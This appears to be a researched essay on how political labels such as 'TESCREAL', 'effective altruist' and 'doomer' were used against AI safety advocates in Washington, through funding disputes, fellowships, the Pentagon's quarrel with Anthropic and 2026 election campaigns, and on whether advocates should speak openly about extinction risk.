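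The thesis holds that these beliefs drive the pursuit of AI. Believers want to build a superintelligent machine because it looks like the shortest route to the posthuman paradise. They also fear it, because a machine that escaped control would destroy that paradise along with everyone alive. Gebru and Torres call the hope and the fear "two sides of the same coin". On this account, accelerationists and doomers share a worldview and disagree about the odds of disaster, while the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause, sits between them. *Whose Safety?* (2026), an academic paper that builds on the thesis, adds that the threat of apocalypse drives members of the bundle to develop AGI first, rather than deterring them.

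Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on this history. According to the paper's abstract, as reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific application, but they can't properly test an undefined one such as AGI for safety. Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to build well-defined systems with a limited scope. Many AI safety advocates could adopt this argument as it stands, and a legislator who accepted it would have a reason to regulate AGI development more strictly.

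### How much the seven overlap

The evidence for overlap is good among founders and funders. Goertzel popularized the term AGI, which he got from Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind. Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit, a conference that helped DeepMind get early funding from Thiel. Jaan Tallinn, another early investor in DeepMind, co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Bostrom's institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Dario Amodei was an early effective altruist, and Elon Musk called a longtermist book "a close match for my philosophy".

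Some of the money reached Washington. *High Tech, High Minded*, an article in the student magazine Brown Political Review, reports that Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 to increase oversight and support safety work. It also funded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Horizon Institute, which both support people who advise on policy. The article treats this funding as fairly benign because Open Philanthropy earns nothing from its grants and the people it funds often propose rules that would reduce AI companies' profits.

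The best evidence that people given the TESCREAL label share ideas comes from a critic of the acronym. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Brennan accepts that Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, and Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed it up, argue from common premises. In Brennan's account, both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to decide what happens, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose agreement on voting and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant. Brennan thinks the concept can clear things up for a confused outsider.

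The overlap is less convincing as evidence of common descent. Torres derives effective altruism from Rationalism, but Brown Political Review traces it to the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who took from Peter Singer the idea that people have a strict duty to give to charity. That lineage doesn't include the Extropians. Torres's *TESCREAL*, an entry for an Oxford reference work, also traces the bundle to both 19th-century Russian Cosmism and eugenics. Movements with several ancestors can still resemble one another, but it is harder to say which ancestor explains the resemblance.

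The eugenics claim rests partly on the movements' intellectual roots and partly on attitudes within them. The biologist Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Bostrom sent a racist email to the Extropian mailing list and apologized in 2023, but Torres considered the apology inadequate. Bostrom has also listed the chance that less intelligent people will have more children as a possible existential risk. A former effective altruist told Vox that leaders of the movement had tested a scoring system that subtracted points from members with an IQ below 120.

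A policymaker might reasonably think less of some of these people, but this is weak evidence about AI safety advocates in general. According to Jaiswal's summary, the paper acknowledges that people working on AGI may not notice how close they are to these communities, and that not everyone who wants to build AGI holds these views. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a public guide based on the paper, includes a similar caveat. People tend to leave this caveat out when they apply the label to a particular person.

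### Advocates of a halt beside advocates of speed

Torres has been inconsistent about who counts as a TESCREAList. Early in the Truthdig article, the term means "someone who endorses most or all of this bundle", but later it means anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". The second definition is much broader. It would include a person who donates to malaria charities through an effective altruist group and enjoys reading LessWrong, whatever they think about mind uploading. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has joked about being grouped this way: "I've never in my life met a cosmist; apparently I'm great friends with them."

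Brennan mainly objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone taking part, and writes as though accepting one of the seven ideas meant accepting the rest. Many effective altruists worry about advanced AI and reject transhumanism. James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, both favor a left-wing futurism. They go further than Brennan, and on the institute's blog they called the TESCREAL thesis a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with mutually exclusive tenets. They were still contesting the acronym in November 2025, on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?*

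"Conspiracy theory" seems too strong for the paper, which relies mostly on public documents and says that a worldview can shape an industry even if some people in it don't share it. The term better fits some of the popular writing. For example, Torres wrote in Truthdig that these ideologies had "infiltrated the highest echelons of power".

Torres answers the objection that the TESCREAL ideologies disagree by arguing that their disputes are small variations on one vision. *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym?* describes an imaginary party in Silicon Valley where the guests quarrel about AI. One wants humans to upload their minds and join the machines, another is content for machines to replace humanity, and a third, who works in AI safety, wants a temporary halt until researchers can give a superintelligence human values. Yet all of them want somebody to build superintelligence eventually, and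 all hope that conscious posthumans will fill the universe. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, quotes Torres saying that effective altruists and accelerationists have visions of the future that are "more or less identical".

This is a decent reply if the subject is what people hope will have happened in a thousand years. But legislators have to decide what companies may do in the next few years, and the people given the label disagree completely about that. The reply also depends on how common the vision is. Torres writes that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, while one LessWrong reader guessed 5 to 10% of adults there and under 20% of technology workers. Neither cited a survey. Advocates who came to AI safety recently, through jobs, children or alarm at the news, are the least likely to share the vision.

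Sorting people by policy instead puts Torres and Yudkowsky on the same side. Both would vote to halt the most advanced AI, and Andreessen would vote against it. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Brennan quotes an earlier essay in which Torres wrote that if technology keeps developing at its current rate, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if". A lawmaker who accepted the TESCREAL thesis might therefore stop talking to MIRI but still vote for much of what MIRI wants.

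### What origins can and can't settle

Even if the history is entirely right, it doesn't settle whether an advanced AI system could escape human control, because a warning's truth doesn't depend on where it came from. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual and has little to do with ethical theory, because whether people worry more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they expect AI to threaten extinction within 30 years.

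Torres's best reason for thinking ethical theory does matter is longtermist arithmetic. Bostrom has considered a 1% chance that the future could contain 10^52 digital lives, which gives an expected 10^50 lives. Reducing the probability of extinction by just 10^-20 would then be worth 10^30 lives, which no present concern could outweigh. Torres fears that someone who believes this could justify almost anything, including harm to people alive today.

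An advocate can reject the calculation and remain just as worried, because a 1% chance of killing the eight billion people now alive comes to 80 million expected deaths without counting future people. Brennan makes the related point that the people who worry about dangerous AI believe it is fairly likely and coming soon. Hardly anyone has rearranged their life around a one-in-a-billion chance. Philosophers in these circles mostly treat arguments from minuscule probabilities as paradoxes to be solved, and many effective altruists talk of "getting off the crazy train", meaning that they refuse to follow an argument past some point. Brennan admits that they are uncomfortable when asked how they chose where to stop.

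The accusation most likely to alarm a legislator concerns nuclear war. In 2023 Yudkowsky argued in Time for enforcing a halt to AI with military strikes on data centers, even at some risk of a nuclear exchange. Torres cites this as a case of the ends justifying the means. Brennan replies that Yudkowsky was describing how states might enforce an international treaty, that governments have weighed nuclear risk against other dangers since 1945, and that Torres's own moratorium would also need some enforcement. The reply is fair up to a point, but an advocate who has to explain this context loses much of a half-hour meeting.

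Both sides sometimes argue against the person instead of the position. Brennan's essay says almost nothing about eugenics and ends by attributing Torres's critique to a rejection of technological progress, but someone who wanted to end economic growth could still be right about longtermism. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the same method against the people who invented the label, tracing their talk of millenarian religion to theological quarrels of the early and middle 20th century, though one could presumably do this to anybody.

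Advocates' origins do affect how far to trust their testimony. A lawmaker who can't judge the technical argument has to judge the people making it, and ten advocates who share a funder and a web forum provide fewer than ten independent opinions. The sensible response is to ask people from elsewhere, such as Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, whose standing comes from decades of university research. If they are worried too, the advocates' history would be a much weaker reason for doubt.

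### Who uses the word

Torres acknowledges that the people the word describes regard it as a term of abuse, perhaps a slur. Torres says this "isn't entirely inaccurate", because its inventors meant it for people they consider racist, sexist and dangerous. So calling an advocate a TESCREAList is an accusation, even if the speaker considers it a neutral description. The philosopher Seth Lazar has called the concept "highly polemical" and says it ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that whether something is polemical depends on who is judging.

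The term has spread among academics. *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym?* mentions a much-cited article, a 16,000-word encyclopedia entry and a widely shared talk by Gebru. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), which maps the disputes between researchers in AI ethics and those in AI alignment, records that some in the first group think these ideologies undermine "the moral and intellectual legitimacy" of the second group's work. These researchers are discounting other researchers' work, which is the discounting step in the causal chain. *Whose Safety?* shows that scholars were still building on the thesis in November 2026. Some have stretched it a long way, as when Neşe Devenot applied the acronym to financial and technology elites who promote psychedelic drugs as medicine.

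Journalists adopted the label quickly. By June 2023, the Financial Times, Business Insider and VentureBeat had all used or examined it, and The Washington Spectator had published a long explanation. Scientific American and Prospect followed within about seven months. In July 2025, the British left-wing magazine Tribune relied on Torres to explain the subject in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025). Most of this coverage is about billionaires and the heads of AI companies, and much of it doesn't mention that AI safety advocates lobby against those companies. Andreessen put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while, which suggests that he didn't find the accusation very damaging.

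Civil society groups, including Globaia, the Center for Genetics and Society, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute and DAIR, have mainly passed the thesis on. Groups like these talk to officials, so they could plausibly bring it into government, but republishing a paper falls far short of persuading a minister with it.

There is very little evidence that the label has reached legislators. In June 2023 Torres wrote that policymakers and political leaders "know little about these ideologies". The host of a later discussion with Gebru and Torres, Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, said that the ideologies increasingly influence policy debates. Even if true, that claim is about the influence of longtermists and their allies, and gives no reason to think that lawmakers have heard the label. The closest thing to a use of the word in advice to policymakers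 is the Brown Political Review article. Its author calls the grouping crude but, rather than dismissing the people in it, urges Washington to "be willing to explore the perspectives of TESCREALists".

Neither the promoters nor the critics of the word "TESCREAL" point to a legislator who has used it in a speech, a hearing or a bill. This is only weak evidence that no legislator has. A proper test would be to search the Congressional Record, Hansard, the European Parliament's documents and the evidence that committees receive, but nobody in the dispute appears to have published such a search. The word may well appear in written evidence, since the academics and campaigners who use it also write to committees, but that would show only that a witness knew it. Evidence of influence on lawmakers would be a member repeating the word, or a committee report citing it as a reason to give a witness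 less weight.

The idea could also spread without the acronym. An aide who read the Financial Times in 2023 may remember only that the people worried about AI belong to some strange movement with rich backers, and a search for "TESCREAL" would miss that. Other writers have coined different names for much the same phenomenon, including "the ideology of technological salvation" and "the Nerd Reich". The Trump administration officials Anton Leicht describes did not need a theory about eugenics to discount advice according to who funded it.

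Torres concedes that TESCREAL is a strange word that has to be explained. This is a serious handicap in a congressional hearing, where a member typically has five minutes to ask questions and would use one of them to explain the acronym. Opponents who wanted to discredit a witness could use terms that needed less explanation, such as "doomer" and "effective altruist".

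## How "effective altruist" and "doomer" became political labels in Washington

Many people in Washington first heard of effective altruism because of Sam Bankman-Fried. He funded the movement and spent heavily on American elections before FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. In spring 2022, his political fund, Protect Our Future, spent at least $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist running for a House seat in Oregon.

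Flynn's campaign suggests that the association could hurt a candidate before anyone knew about the fraud. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), Flynn had grown up in Oregon but had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and voted in only two of the previous 30 elections. One constituent called him "Mr. Creepy Funds" and another thought he was a Russian bot. He lost the primary. The nickname, at least, was about his money rather than his beliefs.

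A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven fraud charges in November 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Critics could now link his crime to effective altruism. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* recalls that the philosopher William MacAskill had taught Bankman-Fried to "earn to give", and suggests that this principle easily becomes a belief that the ends justify the means. The "bait-and-switch" is that a movement known for malaria nets turned out to be funding work on AI doom. An advocate whom opponents called an effective altruist therefore had to address the fraud as well as defend an unusual worry.

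The name "effective altruism" did not become toxic in Washington right away. In October 2023, while Bankman-Fried was on trial, Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* complained that the name still seemed to have good associations there.

### Advisers on a donor's payroll

The complaint was a response to an investigation by Brendan Bordelon of Politico, who had reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a young nonprofit. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Horizon trains people with technical skills and helps them find government placements of a year or two.

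*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reported which senators had taken the fellows. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading Congress's inquiry into AI, and his three top lieutenants on the subject each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licenses for advanced AI and whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

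Journalists complained that the beliefs were strange and that a private donor was influencing legislation out of public view. Bordelon wrote that many AI thinkers saw threats to human survival as "science-fiction concerns", remote from present harms such as facial recognition systems that misidentify Black people. Lazzaro called the donor's influence covert and said the fellows were swaying officials "quietly from the inside".

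The evidence of secrecy is mixed. Open Philanthropy had said on its website that fellows would help with "drafting legislation", Horizon published profiles of some fellows, and a 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay their salaries. An episode at the think tank RAND looks more secretive. Jeff Alstott, a scientist there, emailed a detailed licensing plan to people in the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations, and asked them to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". He said he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $5 million for AI risk research that same month.

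Some critics also suspected a commercial motive. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that licensing would lock in the advantage of OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had ties to Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz. A spokesman for Open Philanthropy replied that licensing would burden the biggest companies most, but other experts disputed this. The blog Naked Capitalism went further, suggesting that AI investors were spreading panic because they had found no other way to keep small competitors out.

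Milder wording doesn't answer a charge of self-interest. Advocates could respond by disclosing their funders and supporting rules that would cost those funders money. But an adviser who privately fears extinction and talks in public only about licenses is behaving roughly as the critics allege.

Horizon said in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* that "we do not take or advance particular policy positions", that its fellows span the ideological spectrum and that the host offices direct their work. It also said it does not screen applicants for their views. Some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments and against burdensome regulation. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has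 an interest. Horizon's reply doesn't fully answer this objection, because a donor can affect policy by choosing which subjects Congress gets free experts on, without telling the experts what to think.

The reporting evidently didn't stop lawmakers from taking the fellows. About two years later or more, the Washington Examiner counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones since the program began. One host was Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, and many fellows went on to permanent government jobs.

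### Attacks from both sides

Conservative and left-wing writers objected to the same network for different reasons. The Daily Caller News Foundation retold Bordelon's story and called Open Philanthropy a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organization. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* blamed think tanks with effective altruist funding for the Biden administration's hawkish China policy, especially the limits on semiconductor exports announced in October 2022. The Washington Examiner was also suspicious of the fellows' work on export controls. It asked whether Banks's fellow had shaped his bill, which would put American buyers of advanced chips ahead of foreign ones, but Banks's office did not answer. National security hawks wanted export controls for their own reasons, so the policy would have had supporters without effective altruists.

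In March 2024, the Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* used both labels and focused on the beliefs of the people they described. It described "new age ideologues" who think AI will become conscious and wipe out humanity, though the usual argument for extinction risk does not require AI to be conscious. Its main example was Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had put the chance of catastrophe at about 50%. VentureBeat had reported that staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology were close to revolt over a plan to hire him for the government's new AI Safety Institute.

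This is one of the few cases in which people cited an advocate's extinction estimate as a reason to keep him out of a specific job. He got the job the following month. As in the earlier complaint about openness, some Democrats and Republicans had also demanded more transparency about the links between effective altruists, RAND and the new institute.

A former Biden official later told Politico, in a remark that Transformer quotes, that people in Silicon Valley saw effective altruists as "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", while on the left in Washington "they think EAs are the devil". The label can't have had a single political meaning if industry associated it with support for regulation and the left associated it with industry itself.

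### The White House and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

"Doomer" had a clearer meaning, at least among people who wanted AI to develop faster. According to Techdirt, followers of the effective accelerationism movement dismissed anyone who questioned their program as a "decel" or a "doomer". In 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as President Trump's White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, also used the word.

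In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", in response to a post by its co-founder Jack Clark. He held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The next month he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces the claim to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a halt. Weiss-Blatt argues that a few effective altruist donors, including Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk.

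As proof that this "propaganda money" had worked, Sacks cited polls in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in many ways besides their exposure to Open Philanthropy. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the fears these donors are known for. That fits the survey in which existential risk was the weakest theme in every group. If the donors' money had changed public opinion, it would presumably have moved it closer to their own concerns.

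Sacks thought the advocates had persuaded too many people, and he did not treat them as cranks who could be ignored. Open Philanthropy still presented its view as mainstream in its reply. A spokesperson told Roytburg that leaders "across the political spectrum" shared its view that AI posed unprecedented risks.

Critics also accused advocates who rarely led with extinction of hiding their funding. Humans First, whose organizer Alex McCoy prefers to begin with jobs and children, presented itself as a nonpartisan movement of everyday people. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* called it a fake grassroots campaign that effective altruists meant to use to infiltrate the right, and described their agenda as "a censorship power play". Sacks attacked the group in similar terms on X and recommended an article by The Dossier's author. Leading with other issues did not protect Humans First from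 this criticism, because its critics had looked up its donors.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The most senior official to use the label was Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, in February 2026. Anthropic had been negotiating for months over the military's use of its Claude models. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), the company said it supported all lawful national security uses except mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted no exceptions.

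*Department of War*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces what Hegseth wrote on 27 February when the talks failed. He accused Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, of trying to strong-arm the military while "cloaked in the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", and said the terms of the company's "defective altruism" would never outweigh the safety of American troops. He then ordered his department to designate the company a supply chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing business with it. Trump directed every federal agency to stop using its products.

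Hegseth attached the label to a drastic decision, but the dispute was about who controls a weapon, and he did not mention extinction. The label was also one of several insults. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Trump called the company "WOKE", and the Pentagon's top official for research and technology said Amodei was "a liar" with "a God-complex".

Anthropic sued, and in March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures. She noted that the department's own records gave the company's "hostile manner through the press" as the reason for the designation (Washington Examiner, *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*). In a fuller ruling in August, Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticizing the government, and had no articulable basis for believing it would sabotage its model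 (Huamani, 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance’*). By then, the government's lawyers had conceded that Hegseth's initial order to contractors had "no legal effect" (Law & Crime, *Judge finds 'empty invocation of national security' was no 'blank check'*).

According to that finding, Anthropic's offense was refusing the Pentagon's terms and saying so publicly. A company with no ties to effective altruism might have been treated the same way, though the dispute might have been quieter if the administration had liked the company better. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the break, but that doesn't show whether Anthropic's reputation affected its treatment, because the two companies also differed in their politics and conduct.

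One reader of the forum post said they had never been prouder to be an effective altruist. Another thought the movement had a public relations problem with half of the American political spectrum and was making it worse, even though AI safety did not have to be divisive.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Elections offer a different test, because a campaign group that pays for advertising has reason to find out which attacks work. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums independently of candidates). It and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

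Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*, which summarizes Washington Post reporting, says the group aims "to quash a philosophical debate" over the risk of AI overpowering humanity. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that industry super PACs, including Leading the Future, also called AI safety advocates "doomers" who were impeding American progress. Nathan Leamer, director of the allied group Build American AI, told the New York Post that a "huge ecosystem" was pushing "AI doomerism with zero regard for the consequences". In support, the newspaper cited a report that put the donor network's spending at $5.9 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls this deceptive. The figure is nearly six times Weiss-Blatt's estimate of spending on existential risk and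 presumably includes a lot of giving to other causes.

The group's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman running in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that makes large AI companies publish information about safety. Newsday reports that this legislation had angered the industry.

Voters mostly heard about Bores's earlier job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration agency ICE. The main television attack accused him of profiting from technology that powered deportations. City & State (2026) reported that Think Big, an affiliate of Leading the Future, had spent $326,000 on one such ad by January, after nearly $120,000 on an earlier attack. Bores's lawyers demanded that it stop.

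In March, *The Industry That Shared SBF's Donor Circles Is Now Using His Name* (Grigera Naón, 2026) described a mailer that tried to tie Bores to Bankman-Fried, and so indirectly to effective altruism. According to TodayOnChain, the mailer cited a $100,000 donation from Bankman-Fried's political network and alleged that his associates were now funding Bores's campaign. Bores's team joked that the super PAC was sending grievances from tech Twitter to people who had never heard the word "doomer". That is campaign spin, but the super PAC's spending also suggests that the word meant little to voters. Its founders use "doomer" freely, yet it spent its television money on ads about deportations, which Manhattan Democrats already cared about.

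The attacks may have helped Bores at first. Weigel (2025) wrote in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores was far from the front of the field until Leading the Future singled him out. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that the group had spent $8 million against him by the end, while super PACs that favor AI safety, including one backed by Anthropic, had spent $19 million supporting him.

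Bores lost on 23 June. With 85% of votes counted, Micah Lasher had 39% and Bores 35%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). It would be a stretch to attribute the defeat to the labels, since Lasher was the favorite and had $10 million in help from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Lasher told both sets of companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you", and he promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores, whom the industry had helped to defeat.

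Doug Fiefia won his Republican primary in Utah on the same day, after the White House had pressured him over his AI bill, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported.

### The November midterms

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October the industry's super PACs were changing tactics in response to a backlash in both parties. Crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). They had spent $74.7 million on the losing campaigns in those races and $28.3 million on the winning ones. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that the groups could still advertise a good record because they had also backed many candidates in safe seats.

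Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, including a South Carolina candidate who was the groups' biggest bet of the general election (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, the pro-safety organization that had supported Bores, called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's fight against regulation, though it had an obvious interest in saying so.

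This is a very rough test of the labels. Democrats did well generally, so Republicans with industry money might also have lost without it. White's totals combine AI with cryptocurrency, and they don't show how often ads used the word "doomer" or mentioned effective altruism. A candidate can also win even if an insult is effective. At most, the results show that the groups whose allies used the labels freely did not win the contested races, though they had the money to reach any voter in the country with them.

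Association with the AI industry seems to have been the more popular line of attack. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that campaigns against large technology companies, found 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats or their allies used paid messages about tech accountability. The group had found only two ads mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. One of the new ads attacked Laurie Buckhout, a Republican in North Carolina, for being supported by an AI super PAC. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) emphasizes anger about data centers. Voters can be angry about data centers without having an opinion about doomers, and the industry doesn't address their complaint by calling its critics doomers.

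### Did the labels change any decision?

None of the decisions described here clearly depended on these labels. Lawmakers kept taking Horizon fellows, and Christiano got his job. According to Judge Lin, Anthropic was punished for its public criticism.

The "doomer" label may have given officials a way to explain their opposition to state AI laws rather than a reason for it. In 2025 Congress rejected a moratorium on such laws almost unanimously, and Trump then issued an order challenging them anyway, as Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* recounts. Sacks published his "Doomer Industrial Complex" post between the vote and the order. But industry had wanted to stop state regulation before he wrote it, and the administration's allies had already tried to do so through the moratorium.

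Fear of the money behind the labels could matter more than the labels. Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PACs spend partly to send a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future's message is that anyone who pushes AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target. *The Influence Machine*, a Substack post, repeats a report on LessWrong that policy contacts in Washington said the message was working, and that advisers were telling members of Congress to avoid pro-safety positions. This account is third-hand and predates the industry's losses in November. If true, it suggests that politicians expected attack ads, not that they thought the advocates odd.

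Somewhat better testimony supports the claim that the fight between the camps made AI safety partisan. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, said in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer that policymakers had come to see AI safety as something either to embrace or, like the Trump administration, to resist. She attributed this to the large sums of money going into both camps. Her account fits Leicht's report that administration officials discount advice they can link to the field's main funders.

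Congress seems to have been more forgiving. In August 2026 Sacks, by then out of office, was still accusing Amodei of regulatory capture (Fortune, 2026), but more lawmakers called for new rules after the two Anthropic researchers gave their warning in September.

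## What is lost when advocates leave out the risk they fear most

Advocates who avoid mentioning extinction to lawmakers usually talk about bioweapons, cyberattacks, deepfakes or jobs instead, and hope to raise extinction later. This may spare them some ridicule, though the record in Washington suggests that ridicule has hurt advocates less than they feared. The losses from leaving extinction out are harder to see, because journalists don't report on meetings where it didn't come up.

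Some critics of this caution say that listeners can sense when an advocate is holding back, and others say that the resulting laws address the wrong problem or don't last. Critics also worry that organizations that hide their views for long enough become unable to express them. The evidence for these claims is uneven.

### Embarrassment and suspicion

The claim about listeners comes mainly from MIRI's president, Nate Soares, in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He writes that people are good at reading social cues, so listeners will tend to treat the belief that AI will kill everyone as shameful if advocates act ashamed of it, and are more likely to take the threat seriously if advocates act as though it is obvious and serious. By courage he means naming the real problem, which he thinks doesn't require rudeness. An advocate can tell a senator that the senator needn't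 agree, and then work with them on shared interests.

If Soares is right, some of the experience behind the cautious advice is misleading. When an advocate raised extinction without conviction, saw an aide wince and concluded that the subject put policymakers off, the aide may have been reacting to the delivery. This is a reasonable warning about anecdotes, but Soares's claim is hard to refute because he could blame any failure on a lack of conviction.

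One commenter agreed that advocates shouldn't sound ashamed, but thought they were wrong to treat a belief as obvious when their audience doesn't. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they're idiots, and will feel less free to ask why anyone holds the belief. The commenter advised stating the concern plainly while making clear which parts are contentious. Soares accepted that it helps to consider what listeners already believe, and said he didn't want anyone to pretend that a belief was obvious.

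Soares also argues that lawmakers find it "fishy" when people with an enormous fear make modest demands. He asks why people who really believed that everyone was going to die would propose a bill that requires annual reports. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to his book with Yudkowsky, he adds that when people argue for concerns they consider secondary, their arguments don't quite make sense, for the same reasons that they consider those concerns secondary. Listeners, he says, conclude that they are confused or hiding something.

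But legislators are used to people who ask for much less than they want. As another commenter pointed out, someone who thinks climate change is a catastrophe can support solar subsidies without arousing suspicion. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, which sets out the institute's aim of persuading major powers to shut down frontier AI development, itself notes that policymakers "deal mostly in compromise". An advocate who says "I think this could kill everyone, and incident reporting is what you could pass this year" explains why the request is so much smaller than the fear, while one who mentions only incident reporting leaves the lawmaker to discover the fear elsewhere, perhaps in an article about the advocate's donors. So the argument that small requests from frightened people arouse suspicion counts more against hiding the fear than against asking for small things.

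Advocates sometimes try to sound reasonable by saying that even a tiny chance of extinction deserves attention because the consequences would be so large. A commenter warned that people hear such arguments often and have learned to ignore them. The commenter also reported that readers of blogs critical of effective altruism often regard them as a rhetorical trick. Soares agreed that this way of talking does a lot of damage when the speaker believes the danger is substantial. Such an advocate risks sounding odd and still doesn't convey how worried they are.

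### What the endorsements show

Soares's evidence that blunt talk works comes from private conversations and from the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. At a dinner in late 2024, he encouraged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really thought. The strongest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence might wipe out humanity in a process that could begin within three years.

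For the book, Soares reports whom he and Yudkowsky asked for endorsements and how they responded:

- Famous people who received unsolicited emails, including Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, seldom replied.
- Most people working in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, though some of the officials praised the book in private.
- Of about seven national security professionals, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.
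- People whom the pair could reach through some distant acquaintance, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, mostly responded well, and most offered a solid endorsement.

Soares admits that this evidence is "filtered in some ways". The LessWrong moderator who featured the post found it only moderately convincing, because the case depends heavily on how the authors collected the endorsements. Someone involved with the book, and therefore not a neutral judge, wrote that the endorsements would have been surprising even if they had been cherry-picked.

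Cherry-picking is less of a worry with the national security group, since five out of seven leaves little room for selection after the fact, but the authors still chose whom to approach. All six of the national security and foreign policy figures quoted in the book's online supplement had left the government or military posts that made their opinions valuable, so they had less to lose than a serving official. The retired general Jack Shanahan, who gave the qualified statement, doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction but thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. His response is encouraging in a different way, because it shows that someone can doubt the central claim and still listen to the people making it.

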